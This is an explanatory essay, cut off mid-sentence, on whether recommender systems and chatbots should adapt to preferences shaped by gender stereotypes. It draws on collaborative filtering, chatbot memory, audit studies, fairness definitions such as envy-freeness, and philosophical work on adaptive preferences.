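# Should recommender and conversational systems adapt to stereotyped user preferences?

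## How recommenders and chatbots adapt to users, and where stereotypes enter

A recommender system picks items for a person from a collection too large to browse, such as films, products or university courses. A conversational system, or chatbot, answers in text and often makes recommendations too. Both personalise their output according to what they know or infer about the user. Some of that information concerns gender, race, class or age, and people hold stereotypes about groups defined in these ways. A stereotype is a belief that members of a group share some trait, taste or role, applied to individuals without evidence about them. Researchers disagree about what a system should do when a stereotype has influenced what a user wants or what the system infers the user wants.

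If two students, a woman and a man, ask the same system what to study, it might suggest psychology to her and computer science to him. The system may have relied on assumptions about women and men. It may instead have used what each student had liked and clicked on, which showed different interests. Or she may have told it that she wants to work with people, and he that he wants to build things. The suggestions would be the same in each case, but any objection to them would depend on how the system arrived at them.

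In a survey of more than 5,000 US students by the education company EAB, 46% said they use AI tools in their college search, up from 26% in spring 2025 (*Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search*, 2026). About 18% had dropped a college from consideration because of information in AI-generated search results. *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026) reports from the same survey that the tools also influence what students choose to study.

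### Collaborative filtering

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who have had similar tastes so far will continue to. The method needs little more than a record of who liked what. In the invented table below, a 1 means the user liked a page on that subject.

| User | Dance | Baking | Football | Maths puzzles | Chosen subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Psychology |
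| User 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Psychology |
| User 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Computer science |
| User 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Computer science |
| The woman | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| The man | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |

A simple recommender counts the columns on which each student matches each earlier user. The woman matches user 1 on all four columns, user 2 on three, and users 3 and 4 on one each, so it recommends psychology to her. The man matches user 3 on all four, user 4 on two, user 1 on one, and user 2 on none, so it recommends computer science to him.

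Users 1 and 2 are women and users 3 and 4 are men, though the table doesn't show this. The system had no data on gender, but it still learned a gendered pattern because dance and football were proxies for gender. Both students like maths puzzles, the only column obviously relevant to computer science, but this shared interest did not make their recommendations more similar.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, built a full-sized version for college majors out of Facebook data: 16,619 users, more than 140,000 things they could like, and 1,380 fields of study. Their model represents each user as an embedding, a list of 100 numbers, which training adjusts until the numbers predict the user's likes well. A second model then turns the embedding into a ranking of majors. The team kept gender out of the training of the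 embeddings. Afterwards they averaged the embeddings of the women and of the men, took the difference and scaled it to length one:

$$v_B = \frac{v_{female} - v_{male}}{\lVert v_{female} - v_{male} \rVert}$$

The result is a direction in the space of tastes. The further a user's embedding lies along it, the more that person's likes resemble those of the average woman in the data. The averages of almost any two groups differ a little, so the existence of such a direction proves nothing by itself. It matters to the extent that it affects how the system ranks majors. The two students' next clicks are then added to the data the system learns from.

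### How a chatbot comes to know its user

A chatbot usually runs on one language model for everybody and adapts to each user mainly through the text the model receives along with the question. This text comes from the current prompt, a stored profile (instructions the user has written and notes the system has saved), and past conversations, which the system retrieves or summarises when they seem relevant. Any of it can contain an identity cue, which is anything that signals the user's group. A cue can be explicit, like "I'm a girl in my last year of school", or implicit, like a name, a dialect or a habit of asking about ballet.

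ChatGPT's memory has moved well beyond simple note-taking. When OpenAI launched it in April 2024, the system wrote notes during a chat, mostly after a strong hint such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025, the company added a background process that builds a picture of the user from many past chats. *Dreaming*, an OpenAI post, announced a stronger version of that process, released in June 2026. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that free users would get it within weeks.

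OpenAI counts "I'm vegetarian" as a preference the system should follow. It also counts implicit preferences, so someone who lives near San Francisco should get local suggestions without asking. These uses are hard to object to, but the same mechanism could let months of a woman's chats about babysitting and dance influence the answer when she asks what to study.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use saved notes and old chats and, depending on the user's plan and region, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It may also use the account name when relevant. Users can read a summary of what the system has stored, correct it or switch memory off, but the summary does not cover everything that can shape an answer. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when that is likely to improve the response.

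Users rarely ask for the specific memories that a chatbot saves about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had saved 96% of them without a detected request. They detected requests by searching for words like "remember" and "save", so they will have missed requests worded differently, but a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found a similar share, about 95% of 7,051 memory updates.

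Dash and colleagues also looked at what the notes contained. About half (52%) held psychological information, such as beliefs, desires and fears. One example recorded a user's fear of failure over major career decisions, which is just the sort of note that could colour advice on what to study. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details such as race, religion or health unless the user asked. Even so, 7% of the entries fell into the categories that European data protection law treats as specially sensitive. (A language model did the sorting, and it agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time, so the figure is approximate.)

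### Three routes for a stereotype

**From the group to the person.** A system can know or guess that a user belongs to a group and then apply a belief about that group to the user. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes a program that did this deliberately. The program, Grundy, acted as a librarian and suggested novels. Its creator, the computer scientist Elaine Rich, wanted it to be useful to new users immediately, without a long questionnaire, and she also thought people describe themselves unreliably. Grundy therefore began with stereotypes, by which Rich meant clusters of characteristics that often occur together. Each characteristic had a value and a confidence rating between 0 and 1000.

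When a new user typed the name John Greene, the book recommender Grundy activated its MAN stereotype because of the name "John". It guessed that he would like thrills, suspense and fast plots, tolerate violence, and not care for romance. He then described himself as Jewish, among other things, and from that Grundy guessed that he had liberal politics and an interest in religious questions. It recommended a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun, which he turned down. Grundy then went through its reasons with him one at a time. When he indicated that he had no interest in the relationship of man to God, it replaced its guess with his answer.

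Rich watched 23 people use Grundy. They thought 102 of its 141 suggestions looked good (72%), against 54 of 114 books picked at random (47%). The whole user model therefore beat chance, but the comparison can't show whether the MAN stereotype helped, since Grundy also used the words people chose to describe themselves. MAN was the most heavily used stereotype, and its predicted preference for speed and suspense fell considerably during the trial because the men who took part were mostly intellectuals who liked philosophical novels. A companion paper, *Building and Exploiting User Models* (1979), called stereotypes "inherently imperfect", and Rich noticed that early guesses tend to outweigh later ones because they affect which questions are asked next.

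Grundy stored its assumptions about men in a table that anyone could read and edit, whereas language models pick up such associations from their training text. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran about 14,000 scripted conversations with three small open models. In each, a simulated user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that infer from a model's internal activity which group it associates with the user. Mentions of stereotypically female hobbies such as clothing design shifted the models towards representing the user as a woman. This could happen even after the user had stated a different gender. Meta's Llama 3.1 got the user's gender wrong in up to 38.6% of such conversations.

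The effect on the models' answers was less consistent than the effect on their internal activity. When users asked for things like recommendations or a story, only Google's Gemma 2 consistently brought the stereotyped gender into its replies, with increases of between 7.8 and 26.3 percentage points. Asking the models directly was little use as a check, because they named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers when users had not stated their group.

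**From behaviour that resembles the group's.** The recommendation in the toy table does not rely on any belief about women. The system recommends psychology to the woman because her likes overlap with those of people who chose it, and those people happen to be women. *Break Out of a Pigeonhole* (Ahn and Lin, 2023) uses "stereotyping" only for cases where a recommender treats individuals as having the typical preferences of their group. By that definition, the system isn't stereotyping her if her tastes really are close to those of users 1 and 2, but it would be stereotyping a student with unusual tastes if it pulled their recommendations towards the typical profile anyway. In the paper's tests on film recommendation, this mostly affected atypical users and minority groups.

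Scarce data makes both kinds of shortcut more tempting. Writing about robots in *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) describe the cold start, when a system has almost no history for a new user and falls back on stereotyped assumptions. Rich faced the same problem. They use "personalisation" only when a system builds a model of a particular individual, and call a response to population-level cues "adaptation". By these definitions, recommending psychology to every woman is adaptation to a category rather than personalisation.

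**Stereotypes can enter through the user's own preference.** Suppose the woman writes that she wants a caring profession and has never seen herself as a maths person. The system suggests psychology based on what she wrote, without guessing anything about her gender, and it would give the man the same answer if he wrote the same thing. But social expectations may have helped form her preference. Wang and colleagues cite research in which girls in kindergarten already chose mostly traditionally female careers, and in which women and men of equal measured ability still chose differently. One explanation they report is that the belief that maths is masculine lowers women's confidence in their own ability, which then guides their choices. A preference is stereotype-shaped if the person really has it and expectations about their group helped form it. The system can't tell from the woman's message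 whether her preference is stereotype-shaped.

### The matched audit

Outsiders can test how a system responds to identity cues with a matched audit, in which they send the same request twice, changing only the cue, and compare the outputs. Because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently from day to day, auditors repeat each version many times and look for differences that persist.

In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested a case similar to the two-student one. Their simulated users were final-year undergraduates who asked for three master's programmes where they had a good chance of admission. The basic prompts differed only in the user's gender, nationality and financial background. The study combined three genders, 40 nationalities and three economic classes into 360 profiles, and 10,800 queries to three small open models produced over 25,000 recommendations.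 The models steered women towards social sciences and development studies, and men towards engineering and computer science. They disproportionately recommended gender studies and social work to transgender users.

The basic prompt included nothing about the applicant's interests, so the difference between the answers for women and men can only have come from the stated gender. But it also gave the models little information besides identity, which is an unusual way to ask for advice, and models of seven or eight billion parameters are far weaker than the ones most students now use. The result shows that mentioning gender alone can change which subjects the models suggest, but not how often this happens when a student also describes her interests.

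When real users of different genders get different answers, the gap may come from the identity cue or from differences in what they like. A matched audit holds preferences fixed, so it can detect only the first cause. It is good at catching a system that infers a person's preferences from their group, but the recommender in the toy table would pass because it has no gender field to change. A chatbot that gives every user exactly the subject they ask for would also pass.

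### The question and three positions

Should recommenders and chatbots adapt to what their users want when stereotypes helped to shape it?

One position is that these systems should serve users' preferences, wherever they came from, because the choice of what to study belongs to the student. Another is that they should resist preferences shaped by stereotypes, for instance by showing the woman computer science as well, because a system that only follows such preferences helps sustain the stereotype. A third is that a system should leave identity out of its answers until the user asks for it. It would then consider gender if the woman asks which engineering departments treat women well, but not if she simply asks what to study.

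## The case for serving the preferences users have

The woman in the two-student example is an adult, the degree will be hers, and she has told the system that she wants to work with people. Those who favor serving users' preferences think these facts settle what the system should recommend. If the designers move computer science up her list because they suspect that sexism shaped her preference, they replace her judgment of what is good for her with their own. This is paternalism, which means steering or overriding competent people for their own benefit.

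John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society may coerce adults to stop them harming others, but not for their own good. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, applies a related principle from medical ethics to recommenders. It comes from a treatise by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who write that respect for people's autonomous choices "runs as deep in morality as any principle". Under this principle, doctors must not control a patient's decision and must disclose what the patient needs to know to make it.

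A recommender doesn't coerce anyone, and the woman can ignore computer science wherever it appears. The anti-paternalist objection is therefore strongest against hidden changes, such as demoting psychology to steer her without her knowledge. If the system lists psychology first and adds computer science with a note explaining why, she has more information and the choice is still hers. Someone who favors serving users' existing preferences could accept that, at least if the woman can turn the additions off.

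### What designers don't know about their users

Designers willing to overrule some preferences would still have to work out which ones, and the woman's message doesn't reveal where her wish came from. Statistics about women might show that social expectations explain part of the gap between women's and men's choices, but not whether they explain her preference. Designers who treat her preference as suspect because she is a woman are stereotyping her, which is what they set out to avoid.

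They would also have to decide at what point in a person's life to judge the outcome. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same preference can be bad for a person when judged from one time in her life and unobjectionable when judged from another, because some experiences change what people value. A woman might have good reason at eighteen to keep engineering open, but after a career in nursing that changed what she cares about, she might have good reason at forty to be glad she didn't.

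Second-guessing users' preferences can also insult them. Suppose a woman and a man both type that they would like to be nurses. If the system accepts his preference but attributes hers to stereotypes, only she will be asked to reconsider, and an audit comparing responses to users who differ only in gender would detect the difference. The designers could avoid this by suggesting engineering to everyone who asks about nursing, but the suggestion could still imply that people should be talked out of nursing.

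### Can a preference's origin discredit it?

All preferences have social causes. A man may like computers because his father gave him one, and a woman may have chosen engineering after an outreach programme visited her school. If a recommender ignored every preference with a social cause, it would have almost none left to serve.

Philosophers have argued about a narrower class, adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited or unjust options. The usual illustration is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) takes no stand on whether the standard examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it must be for some reason other than being adaptive.

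An example from Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026) helps show what that could be, though Brown uses it for another purpose. A lawyer chose her career to please her parents and deeply regrets it, because she really wants to paint. We can add a colleague who also went into law to please his parents but loves the work. The two preferences have the same origin, but only hers seems to be a problem, because she doesn't endorse it. On this view, a system concerned about the woman's choice of psychology could ask whether she is happy with it and whether she knows what computer science involves. It could ask the man the same questions, without needing a theory of where either preference came from.

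Philosophers still disagree about whether adaptive preferences are rational. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many are fully rational and worth pursuing. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) responds to Dorsey with an account based on psychology and semantics, but grants that philosophers agree on little about what makes such preferences problematic.

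Dorsey's argument supports the first position less than it may seem to. If the belief that maths is masculine has led the woman to underestimate her ability, her preference is based on a mistake and is defective whatever its origin. Knowing the origin could still help to identify the mistake. The argument rules out dismissing a preference merely because a stereotype helped to form it, but it doesn't show that stereotype-shaped preferences are sound.

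### Envy-freeness

Computer scientists have given the position a mathematical form by borrowing from economists' work on fair division. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, propose that a recommender is fair to its users if it is envy-free:

$$u_i(R_i) \ge u_i(R_j) \quad \text{for all users } i \text{ and } j$$

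Here $R_i$ is the set of recommendations that user $i$ gets, and $u_i(R)$ is how much user $i$ values a set $R$. The condition means that no user would prefer another user's recommendations to their own. Each comparison uses only one person's values, so the condition doesn't require comparing the woman's satisfaction with the man's.

The invented table below gives three users' ratings, out of ten, for four subjects. List A contains psychology and nursing, and list B contains computer science and engineering. The value of a list is the sum of its ratings.

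| User | Psychology | Nursing | Computer science | Engineering | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 7 |
| The man | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| A second woman | 4 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

If the woman gets list A and the man gets list B, neither would want to swap, so the result is envy-free even though the lists have no subject in common. Giving both psychology and computer science would remove the difference, but her total would fall from 16 to 13 and his from 17 to 12. Real users may feel the same way. In the career study by Wang and colleagues, students on average preferred recommendations from which the team had not removed gender.

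Envy-freeness does forbid some stereotyping. If the system gives the second woman list A because most women like it, her list is worth 6 to her, while the man's is worth 15 to her. To avoid envy, the system would have to give her list B.

Do and colleagues compared this standard with a rule that all users should be equally satisfied. They used listening histories from the music service Last.fm and simulated the missing preferences. When they pushed the recommender towards equal satisfaction, total utility fell from 1,726 to 1,552, and 61% of users would have gained more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, by receiving someone else's recommendations. Giving every user the best possible recommendations produced no envy, because nobody can prefer another list to their own best one.

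Checking a real system is harder, because its logs don't show how the woman would respond to the man's list. The team solves this by showing some users recommendations meant for others and recording how they react, while limiting how much worse the service may get. In their experiments they needed only 41 users, each compared with 75 others, however large the database. The resulting certificate covers most users and most comparisons, but not all. Only the platform, or someone it gives access to, can run this kind of audit, whereas outsiders can run a matched audit.

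### Equal treatment and what people want

An earlier paper, *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017), defined preference-based fairness for groups and for decisions such as loans. Under its "preferred treatment" condition, a system may apply different rules to women and men as long as neither group would get more favourable decisions under the other's rule. This allows very large gaps between groups. On artificial data, a classifier that met the condition gave favourable decisions to 20% of one group and 84% of the other. It met the condition because swapping the rules would have lowered those rates to 17% and 83%. Its accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.57 for a classifier that had to give both groups favourable decisions at the same rate.

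Zafar and colleagues also defined preferred impact, under which each group must get at least as many favourable decisions as it would if all groups received them at the same rate. A classifier that met this condition reached an accuracy of 0.76. They acknowledge that equal rates may sometimes be the better goal. Their measure assumes that everyone wants the same outcome, which is reasonable for loans but not for degree subjects.

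*Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) shows how requiring similar outcomes for similarly qualified people can hurt those people. If three equally qualified students each want an interview with a different employer, strict equal treatment requires giving them similar chances with every employer, which rules out giving each student their favourite. The paper proposes allowing unequal treatment when the person affected prefers the result. The gains can be large. In a constructed advertising example, the best total benefit under strict equal treatment was little more than 1/*n* of what was achievable, where *n* is the number of advertising campaigns.

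Another of their examples, closer to the dispute about stereotypes, is a parent who is qualified for a well-paid technology job but is more interested in adverts for children's toys. Strict equal treatment means showing this parent the job advert as often as an equally qualified person without children. Kim and colleagues consider that too restrictive and would let the platform show the toys. But if mothers click on toys more often than fathers do, the job advert will go mostly to men, and under their definition of fairness no one has been wronged. Kim and colleagues concede that a society's idea of fairness may sometimes require going against individual preferences, and leave such cases outside their work.

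A weakness of all these definitions is that they judge recommendations by users' present preferences. Suppose the first woman in the table would have rated computer science 9 and engineering 8 if she had never heard that maths is for boys. List B would then be worth 17 to her and list A still 16, so she would envy the man. With her actual ratings, the same two lists pass easily, because the stereotype has removed her envy without changing the recommendations.

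Envy-freeness is also easy to satisfy. A system can meet it by giving everyone the same poor list, or by never mentioning a subject many users would love, since no user would see others getting something they lack. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, cite work showing that envy-freeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. They argue that fair prediction must account for social conditioning and unequal access to resources, but admit that both are hard to express mathematically.

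### Do clicks show what people want?

A system has to identify users' preferences before it can serve them, and recommenders mostly estimate them from behaviour. Economists use a similar method, revealed preference, to infer what people prefer from what they choose. The economist Amartya Sen criticised this method for decades. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he objected that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to describe her choices, interests, welfare and idea of what should be done. These can differ. The woman might find computer science more interesting, expect to be happier in psychology, and believe she ought to choose whatever lets her support her family.

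Choices also reflect manners and social rules. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells Sen's example of a guest who leaves the last apple on the table out of politeness but would take one if there were two. Going by the choices alone, the guest seems to prefer no apple to an apple and then the reverse. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at the aims, values or norms behind them. A girl who skips a programming video because her friends are watching may also be following a norm. Her click history would record a lack of interest, but the stereotype would have affected her behaviour without changing what she likes.

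Brown applies Sen's criticism to social media. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos, may hate them, or may have stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking. People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences, and can act against them. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown cites, 78% of participants set binding limits on their phone use and kept them into the final weeks, without being paid to. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

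Defenders of the first position can accept all this, because the criticism is about the evidence for preferences, not whether to respect them. They can say that systems should ask users what they want. Brown recommends surveys and better controls, and a chatbot's users already state much of what they want. Designers who can't tell from clicks what a woman likes are in no better position to tell which of her likes come from a stereotype. But defenders who accept the criticism can no longer use their position to justify a feed that maximises clicks, and they may have to support systems that work against a user's habits. If the woman says she wants to see subjects she would normally scroll past, a system that serves her preferences has to show them to her.

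### When the system helped to form the preference

Another objection is that recommenders influence the preferences they later serve, and asking users doesn't answer it. Do and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed, which is reasonable for an audit lasting a few weeks but not for the years in which a teenager's interests develop. Varshney describes a feedback loop between recommendations and behaviour, and cites an experiment in which predictive text made people's writing shorter, more predictable and less colourful. If a system has shown a girl videos about caring for others since she was thirteen, its designers can't treat her liking for them at eighteen as an independent reason to show her more.

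One reply is that people have always formed their preferences with help from parents, friends and teachers, and Brown thinks algorithms can sometimes be useful in the same way. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The suggestions led her to question her sexuality, but she reached the answer herself. A defender can add that designers have no neutral option. A feed that promotes computer science to girls also influences what they like, and even a chatbot that receives no identity cue can give answers that favour one group.

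These replies show that influence alone can't discredit a preference, but some kinds of influence are worse than others. A girl can ask her aunt why she suggested nursing, but users usually can't see why a recommender suggested something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts down contact with her relatives, though she may be seeing the content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations. A preference formed with the help of such a system could much more plausibly be called the user's own. The appeal to adult choice is weakest for preferences formed in childhood.

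## The case against serving preferences shaped by stereotypes

Mill thought adults should be free to run their own lives, but he distrusted some of the preferences they had learned. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he argued that men wanted women to obey them willingly and had used the whole of education to bring this about. Girls, he wrote, were taught from their earliest years that a woman's character should be the opposite of a man's. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* treats this as an early account of adaptive preferences. If Mill was right, satisfying a woman's preferences may benefit the people who shaped them more than it benefits her.

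All preferences have social causes, so anyone who wants systems to resist some preferences needs a way to identify which ones. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests, which give different results for a student who turns down engineering.

### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster raised the problem as an objection to the form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. His *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who decides that some grapes are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. The fox's lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping the grapes from him, but this form of utilitarianism would count keeping them from him as no loss.

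Elster's definition is narrow. The person must once have wanted the thing, and the change must happen without their awareness or control. The change also tends to reverse when circumstances change, whereas what people learn from experience usually stays with them. The student's case would be sour grapes if she enjoyed programming at twelve, found that the school's computer club was all boys, and by fourteen thought computers were dull. If she took a programming course and it bored her, she learned something about herself. If she never considered engineering, Elster's account doesn't cover her, since she had no earlier wish to give up.

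Elster had suggested a check in an earlier essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). If someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped the want. The student passes this check because universities would consider her for either subject. She passes even if she wrongly believes that she couldn't cope with the maths, which suggests that the check misses some of what worries people about stereotypes.

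Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that a preference is suspect if it results from covert influence, meaning that its explanation is one the person must be unaware of. An unconscious origin is not enough, because hunger also arises unconsciously and we don't think it undermines our autonomy. On this view, a student's preference for psychology is not suspect if she can say "I didn't want to be the only woman in the room" and still prefers it. A chatbot could mention this possible reason and let a student judge whether it applies to her.

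Her judgment might not settle the matter, though. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. The stereotype has shaped how she judges her own preferences, and her reluctance may be more independent than that judgment. This is a problem for testing a preference by asking whether the person endorses it. The same stereotype may lead a student to avoid maths and to be glad that she isn't "a maths person".

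### Contentment under deprivation

In writing about people who had never had much, Amartya Sen drew on a health survey that a public health institute carried out near Calcutta in 1944, a year after famine struck Bengal. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation report less dissatisfaction, and that a utilitarian calculation treats their acceptance as if it were well-being. Nussbaum, who discusses the same survey, adds that widowers may have complained more because they had lost the person who looked after them. The gap therefore can't measure how far the widows had adapted.

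She met similar cases in India. A woman called Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women without clean water did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme taught them about health. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity from the local government and did not want to go back to their old way of life.

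Nussbaum agrees with Elster that such preferences are poor guides for politics, but thinks he condemns too many of them. Children who give up wanting to fly like birds are probably better off, and she gave up her own wish to be the best opera singer in the world. She objects when people have adjusted to going without something they have a right to, such as adequate food, bodily safety or equal political rights. So she would agree with Dorsey that adaptation by itself is not the problem. She calls the opportunities everyone should have "central capabilities", and holds that governments should make sure people have them without requiring anyone to use them.

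A student who studies psychology is not deprived of anything on that scale. Her choice would fail Nussbaum's test if engineering departments shut her out or if she thought women had no right to equal pay in engineering, but not if she had a fair chance to study engineering and turned it down. Nussbaum also limits her argument to choosing basic political principles and allows that preferences may deserve more weight elsewhere. A designer who cited her work to justify demoting psychology would be going well beyond what she argued.

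*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) defends preference-based theories against this line of criticism. Deprived women may not actively desire better conditions, but they would still rank those conditions above their own, so a theory that counts preferences can explain why they are badly off. Applied to the student, this means asking what she would choose if she knew both subjects and felt equally welcome in both. Her clicks don't show this, so designers who took her preferences seriously would have reason to find out.

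### When law may override preferences

Many preferences depend on rules and institutions, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this makes them a poor basis for deciding what the rules should be. Nussbaum reports that Sunstein draws on studies of the endowment effect, in which people value an item more when they own it than when they have to buy it. If a government allocates things, asks people what they want and then leaves the allocation unchanged, it has not been neutral, because the allocation influenced their answers.

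In *Preferences and Politics* (1991), Sunstein described three kinds of case in which a democracy may override private preferences. In the first, citizens decide together to pursue aspirations they don't act on as consumers. In the second, unjust conditions or a lack of opportunities have shaped what people want. In the third, people's choices, such as addictive ones, harm them if they keep making them. The student's choice could belong to the second kind if a stereotype about women and maths counts as an unjust condition. It could also belong to the first if voters wanted more women in engineering and funded scholarships for them.

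Sunstein was writing about legislatures, which voters elect and can remove. A company that reorders a list of degrees has no such mandate. But his point about circularity still applies, because a platform can't fully justify a ranking by citing clicks that its earlier rankings helped produce. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Many fourteen-year-olds have only weak preferences about careers, so the first few videos they pick could shape those preferences more than a recommender's designers would expect.

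### Autonomy and flourishing

The philosopher Natalie Stoljar makes the most demanding claim, which she calls the feminist intuition: "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous" (quoted in Lee, *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*). This claim challenges procedural theories of autonomy, under which a preference is a person's own if she has reflected on it in the right way, whatever the preference is for.

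Stoljar explains the dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. One of its examples, from the philosopher Paul Benson, is an eighteen-year-old student who has good grades and many friends but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She might reflect on this and endorse it, because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance. A procedural theory may then have to call her desires autonomous, which many feminists find hard to believe.

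Read strictly, Stoljar's intuition counts against the woman who chose psychology if the expectation that women should care for others influenced her at all, however long she thought about her choice. That seems too strong, since it would also discredit the choice of a woman who is excellent at maths, knows it, and wants to be a therapist. Lee sympathises with Stoljar's attention to social conditions but has reservations about her version of the theory.

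Some milder theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fit the student better. Carolyn McLeod holds that autonomy requires justified trust in oneself, which a person lacks if she underestimates her own competence. A student who avoids engineering because she wrongly thinks she is bad at maths would therefore lack autonomy, but the future therapist would not. Diana Meyers distinguishes autonomy in particular situations from autonomy over the direction of one's life. A girl may reason well about each option she considers, even though her upbringing has reduced the options she regards as possible.

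Applying any of these theories risks insulting the women it is supposed to help. The philosopher Uma Narayan warns against treating women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who veil in public and live in relative seclusion. They know that this limits their education and mobility, but they also value the standing it gives them. A judgment that someone lacks autonomy can also be used to justify interfering with her. David Enoch argues that preferences caused by injustice are deficient in autonomy, and that this affects the reasons against interference. Ordinary people seem reluctant to say that someone lacks autonomy. In the survey study *Adaptive Preferences*, respondents tended to see a woman's acceptance of domestic violence as rational, free and part of who she is.

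Serene Khader avoids the problem by dropping autonomy from the definition. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the three-part test from her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. An adaptive preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing, it must have formed under conditions that don't support flourishing, and there must be reason to think the person might change it after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. Khader does not require the preference to be irrational or unconscious.

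A preference for psychology fails the first part because people can flourish as psychologists, so for Khader it isn't adaptive. A wish to leave school at fourteen because girls don't need education might well meet all three parts. Khader (2020) also opposes theories on which having to negotiate with oppression is in itself evidence of reduced autonomy. A woman who avoids an engineering department because she expects harassment there has made a sensible decision, and correcting her preferences would not improve the department.

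### Effects on other people

If the student's choice rarely fails the tests that best fit her situation, the case for resisting it needs other support. Two arguments for resisting it do not depend on her lacking autonomy.

Adapting to stereotyped preferences can harm the women who still choose computer science. Suppose 100,000 women and 100,000 men ask the same chatbot what to study, and that 20,000 of the women and 40,000 of the men would choose computer science if it came up. The chatbot mentions it only to users whose history suggests an interest in it, including 5,000 of those women and 30,000 of those men. Women's share of the new students then falls from a third to a seventh. The 15,000 women who were never told about the subject may be happy in other fields. But the 5,000 who enrolled will spend their degrees in classes where six out of seven students are men, and girls who look at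 those classes will have more reason to think computing is for boys.

A single language model can give the same stereotyped advice in millions of conversations. Parents and teachers also give stereotyped advice, but theirs varies, so a girl whose mother suggests nursing may have a teacher who suggests physics.

Mill's principle allows society to prevent harm to others, so the charge of paternalism doesn't defeat this argument. It still matters who is responsible for the harm. A woman who studies psychology wrongs nobody, and she has no duty to study engineering so that other women aren't alone in their classes. But the company that operates the chatbot sets a policy for all its users and can foresee the combined result. This gives it a reason to change what the chatbot tends to suggest, but a much weaker reason to work against one student's settled plans, because doing so would treat her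 as a means of improving other women's classes.

The other argument is that nobody can choose an option they never see. The women in Andhra Pradesh had not complained about their water partly because they knew no other way to live. A recommender's mistakes can also go unnoticed. A course it never shows to women will get no clicks from women, which looks like a lack of interest. Every list has to leave things out, but this becomes objectionable when what is left out depends on the user's group. A search box only partly solves the problem, because people search for things they have already thought of.

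### Where gendered interests come from

In the invented figures above, 20,000 women would have chosen computer science if they had heard about it. If the true number were close to 5,000, the chatbot would do little harm. The true number depends on how much stereotypes contribute to the difference between women's and men's interests, and researchers disagree about that.

In a 2009 meta-analysis covering about half a million people, Rong Su, James Rounds and Patrick Armstrong found that, on average, men preferred working with things and women preferred working with people. The difference was large, at 0.93 standard deviations. This result doesn't establish the cause, but some evidence points to biology. Adriene Beltz, Jane Swanson and Sheri Berenbaum reported in 2011 that females with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, which causes unusually high levels of androgens before birth, were more interested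 in things relative to people than their unaffected sisters were.

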